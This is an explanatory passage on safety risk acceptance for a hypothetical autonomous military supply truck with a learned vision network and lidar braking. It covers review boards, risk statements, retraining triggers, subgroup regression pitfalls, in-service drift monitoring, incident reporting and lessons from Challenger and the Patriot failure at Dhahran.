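Each service has a board of specialists who examine a weapon's hazard analyses and test results independently of the program. The Department of Defense's *Preparation Guide for the Joint Services Weapon Safety Review Safety Data Package* (2014) names three: the Navy's Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, the Air Force's Nonnuclear Munitions Safety Board and the Army Weapon System Safety Review Board. When two or more services or defense agencies intend to use a weapon, the boards can review one safety data package through a joint process.

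A board's approval shows the accepting official that independent specialists found the evidence adequate, but the official must still decide whether to accept the risk. The board's review can still stop a program, because a change to the Department of the Air Force's *DAFI 91-205* requires the service's safety office to certify the munitions board's analyses before a new nonnuclear munition enters the inventory.

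The joint process covers weapons, ammunition and items containing explosives, so an unarmed supply truck would probably not need a review, though it might if the program later mounted a gun or smoke launchers on it. Even without a required review, the program could ask people with experience similar to the joint reviewers' to examine its evidence, because otherwise nobody outside the acquisition chain might do so.

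### What the truck's risk statement should contain

The accepting official may read only a page or two, so the summary must include the facts that could change the decision. For the truck, these include the limits that the tests so far support: a network miss rate below 0.001 per encounter and a lidar failure rate below 2 percent when the network misses someone. Over 50 encounters, these limits multiply to 0.001, the entire allowance for Remote, so any chance of brake failure would make the mishap Occasional and the risk High.

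The program can make room by extending the lidar test from 149 successful stops to 299, which supports a limit of 1 percent and halves the product to 0.0005. Suppose it does this and the brake manufacturer's records support a figure of 0.0001 per truck life.

| Item | Entry for the truck |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Truck does not brake in time for a person in its path; Catastrophic |
| Risk level | Serious if the official accepts the substitute tasks below, otherwise High |
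| Tasks not completed | Tracing the weights to requirements; defining the behavior of every weight |
| Substitutes | Data review, and tests on fresh real images from every group of conditions |
| Estimate | Below 0.0006 strikes per truck life; the network and lidar limits hold together with at least 90 percent confidence |
| Tests | 2,995 staged encounters, 10 percent in dust; 299 lidar stops with the network's braking request switched off |
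| Common causes considered | Thick dust, mud, strong light, calibration errors |
| If an enemy fools the camera | Up to 1 strike in 100 such encounters, provided the lidar still works |
| Permitted conditions | Daylight, mapped roads, no snow or thick dust, at most 8 meters per second |
| Acceptance ends if | Weights, camera or area of use change, or dust exceeds 10 percent of encounters |

The risk level entry needs the most care, because unfinished tasks make the software's contribution to risk High by default. A portfolio executive who approves substitutes for those tasks also keeps the risk acceptance decision at their own level. For the first learned component in a portfolio, the program should therefore ask the component acquisition executive to approve the substitutes.

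The official should also see the total risk for the fleet. For 200 trucks, the estimate is at most 0.12 expected deaths over the trucks' lives, or about a one in nine chance of at least one death. The official can weigh this total against the risk of attack on soldiers in crewed trucks more easily than a per-truck probability of 0.0006.

### Retraining as a design change

New weights are a new configuration, and by the reasoning in the NDIA briefing, the earlier risk acceptance doesn't cover them, even if the new network is better. A program may be tempted to treat them as routine maintenance because developers can retrain a network in a weekend without changing any code.

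Rules for autonomous weapons take a similar approach. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), an approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the earlier approval covered. The truck's program can use the first three kinds of change as triggers for its own reviews, even though the truck is not a weapon.

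| Change | What the program must repeat |
|---|---|
| Training images or labels | Coverage table, label checks, separation of training and test encounters; then everything for new weights |
| Weights | Tests of every group, staged encounters, lidar stops in the new network's weakest conditions, search for common causes |
| Camera or lens | Image-size and color checks, then the same tests as for new weights |
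| Computer chip | Response time, and a comparison of scores on the same images; staged encounters if the scores differ materially |
| Brakes or tires | Stopping distance, and the distance at which the network must request braking |
| Area of use | Hazard identification, operational profile, coverage table, tests in any new conditions, common causes |

A change in the area of use is the easiest to miss because nobody modifies the truck. If a unit moves from gravel roads to a town, the weights and checksum stay the same, but children may run out from between parked cars, so the program has to start again from hazard identification.

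### A regression test that passes on average

A regression test compares a new version with the old one to check that nothing has become worse. Suppose the developers retrain the truck's network, and testers run both versions on the same 4,000 images of people. When the network misses a person, the lidar also fails in 1 percent of cases if the person is standing or crouching, and in 20 percent if the person is lying down, because tall grass may hide them. For simplicity, each image stands for one encounter.

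| Posture | Images | Old misses | New misses | Expected strikes, old | Expected strikes, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 3,500 | 7 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Crouching | 400 | 3 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Lying | 100 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| All | 4,000 | 12 | 10 | 0.50 | 1.24 |

The overall miss rate falls from 0.3 to 0.25 percent, so the new version passes a test of the average miss rate. Yet the truck would hit about two and a half times as many people in the same mix of encounters, because the new network makes fewer of the mistakes that the lidar would have corrected and more of those it would not.

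There is some evidence that the new version is worse, but it is limited. If the new version missed both people the old one missed, plus four others, the two versions disagree on four images, all in the old version's favor. That would happen 1 time in 16 if the two networks were equally good. The testers should collect more images of people lying down before they reject the new version, and must not field it in the meantime.

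Checking many groups also produces false alarms. Suppose testers flag any of the coverage table's 24 cells whose result would arise by chance 1 time in 20. If the cells are independent, testers will flag at least one in about 71 percent of tests of a network that has not become worse. Flagged cells should be tested again with fresh images, because a developer who dismisses every flag as chance will eventually miss a real decline.

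### Monitoring the truck in service

Frozen weights don't drift, but the truck's surroundings do. One common measure of drift is the population stability index, which compares the share of each condition in testing, tᵢ, with its share in use, uᵢ:

Σ (uᵢ − tᵢ) ln(uᵢ/tᵢ)

Suppose dust was present in 10 percent of the test encounters but is present in 25 percent of those in service. The index is

0.15 × ln(0.25/0.10) − 0.15 × ln(0.75/0.90) ≈ 0.16

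The truck's program should set its threshold from the hazard, as its risk statement already does by ending the acceptance when dust exceeds 10 percent. A rule of thumb from credit scoring, where the index is popular, classes values from 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change, but at the miss rates used earlier for clear air and dust, this change would double the truck's average miss rate to about 0.0029.

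Drift in conditions is only a warning, since the network may still perform well under the new mix of conditions. Near misses, in which the lidar stops the truck for a person and the network has not requested braking, are more direct evidence. The truck can record each one automatically, with the images and software version.

Such events should be very rare. If 60 trucks each drive 100 hours a month, they meet about 60 people a month, or 180 in three months. At a miss rate of 0.001, the expected number of misses in three months is 0.18, and the chance of two or more is about 1.4 percent. A program could investigate every near miss and suspend driving after two within three months. However, this rule would be slow to detect an increase in the miss rate. Even if the rate rose tenfold, the chance of two or more misses in a given three months would be only about 54 percent.

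The log also omits near misses in which neither the network nor the lidar detected a person, who then jumped out of the way. Guards, local people and drivers behind the truck may be the only witnesses, so the program needs a simple way for them to report these near misses and must not punish a unit for reporting often.

Rollback means restoring an earlier version when the current one proves worse. The truck can store the previous weights with their digital signature so that a mechanic can restore them in minutes. But those weights were accepted for the camera and area of use at that time. If either has changed since, the old weights are as untested as new ones, and the safe response is to park the trucks. Any commander should be able to park them without permission, but returning them to service should require the program's approval.

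### Rapid delivery and pre-agreed change plans

One team needs about six weeks to stage the test's 2,995 encounters, so the truck's program could not retrain every month and repeat the full test each time. Six weeks is also longer than the January 2026 memorandum's 30-day goal for new models. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises portfolio executives the authority to "quickly adjust system features", which may include retraining a network.

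Slow updates also put lives at risk. If the developers have fixed the network's weakness with people lying down, the worse version stays on the road during every week of testing. A second test team would halve the delay without weakening the evidence. The conservative Bayesian method could also cut the test to 830 encounters, or about nine working days. That figure depends on a strong prior belief, which the assessor would need a record of earlier versions to justify, and retraining sometimes breaks such records.

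The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. In December 2022 Congress authorized it to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and in December 2024 the agency issued final guidance on plans for devices with AI. A plan describes the intended changes, sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A change outside the plan generally needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

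A plan for the truck could allow retraining on more images from the permitted conditions, with the same camera and network layout. It would set the limit for each group of conditions, the number of fresh encounters and the rule for rollback. It would exclude new regions, new sensors and any new output, such as steering.

MIL-STD-882E makes no explicit provision for accepting retrained networks in advance, but a program can write a plan for this into its documented approach. The difficulty is as much legal as technical, because an official would be accepting the risk of a network that does not exist yet. It is safer for the official to approve the tests in advance but still sign for each version, promising to decide within a few days if it passes. Approving the tests in advance would save time, because agreeing on which tests to run may take longer than running them.

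### Proposals for AI incident reporting

The armed services already investigate mishaps, and the engineering instruction requires a program's lead systems engineer to help investigate the two most serious classes, A and B. Mishaps are classified mainly by injuries and the cost of damage. If a truck's network misses a person but the lidar stops the truck in time, nobody is hurt and nothing breaks, so other programs using the same backbone may never learn of the network's failure.

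In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024), Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a US system that combines mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. Their proposal is mainly civilian, but the same mix would suit the truck: the program would have to file reports, and bystanders could file them voluntarily. The AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, a narrower bill in the House of Representatives, concerned voluntary reporting through the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A committee approved it in September 2024, but it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

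*AI and International Stability* (2021), by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, suggested an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems, modeled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Such an agreement would help rival forces avoid escalation after a machine behaves unexpectedly, but it would not collect reports of near misses involving supply trucks. None of these proposals appears to have become a reporting duty for US military programs.

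In the meantime, the truck's program can require reports by contract. A useful report gives the software version, the conditions, what each sensor detected and what stopped the truck. The program can share most of this information with other programs after removing the location and unit.

### How acceptance goes wrong

An official who signs one High risk after another may stop reading the statements, especially if nothing has gone wrong. NASA's managers fell into this habit before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In 1985, after damage to the seals in a booster joint, a manager imposed a formal constraint on launches. He then waived it for each later flight, including Challenger's last. Each successful flight made the next waiver easier, although it did nothing to repair the joint. The presidential commission investigating the accident found that senior officials involved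 in the launch decision did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

A program can make it harder to sign acceptances out of routine by requiring each new one to state what has changed since the last and what the program has done to reduce the risk. The component acquisition executive should also see how many High risks are open and how long each has been open. If the truck's risk has been High for three years with the same explanation, the program is no longer treating the acceptance as temporary.

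A waiver can also stay in force after the conditions that justified it have changed. Suppose an official lets the truck drive without its light sensor for a two-month trial on a fenced range, where nobody drives at dusk. The trial goes well, someone extends it, and a unit takes the truck to a depot on a public road, though nobody has decided that it is safe there at dusk. The waiver should therefore name the place, the software version and an end date, and the truck's software should prevent it from driving anywhere else, with any other version or after that date.

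The person who uses the system may never learn its limits. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error in the software grew the longer the system ran, and the battery had been running for more than 100 hours. Four days before the attack, according to the General Accounting Office's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the Army's project office had warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long was too long. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

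The permitted conditions should be on a card in the command vehicle, in words a tired lieutenant can apply: no driving after the light sensor's lamp turns red, and no driving when dust hides the vehicle 40 meters ahead. A truck commander can't tell from "degraded performance in reduced visibility" whether to send the trucks. Before delivery, the program can give the card to a few commanders, describe some situations, and ask whether they would send the trucks. If several get it wrong, the program needs to rewrite the card or build the limit into the truck.
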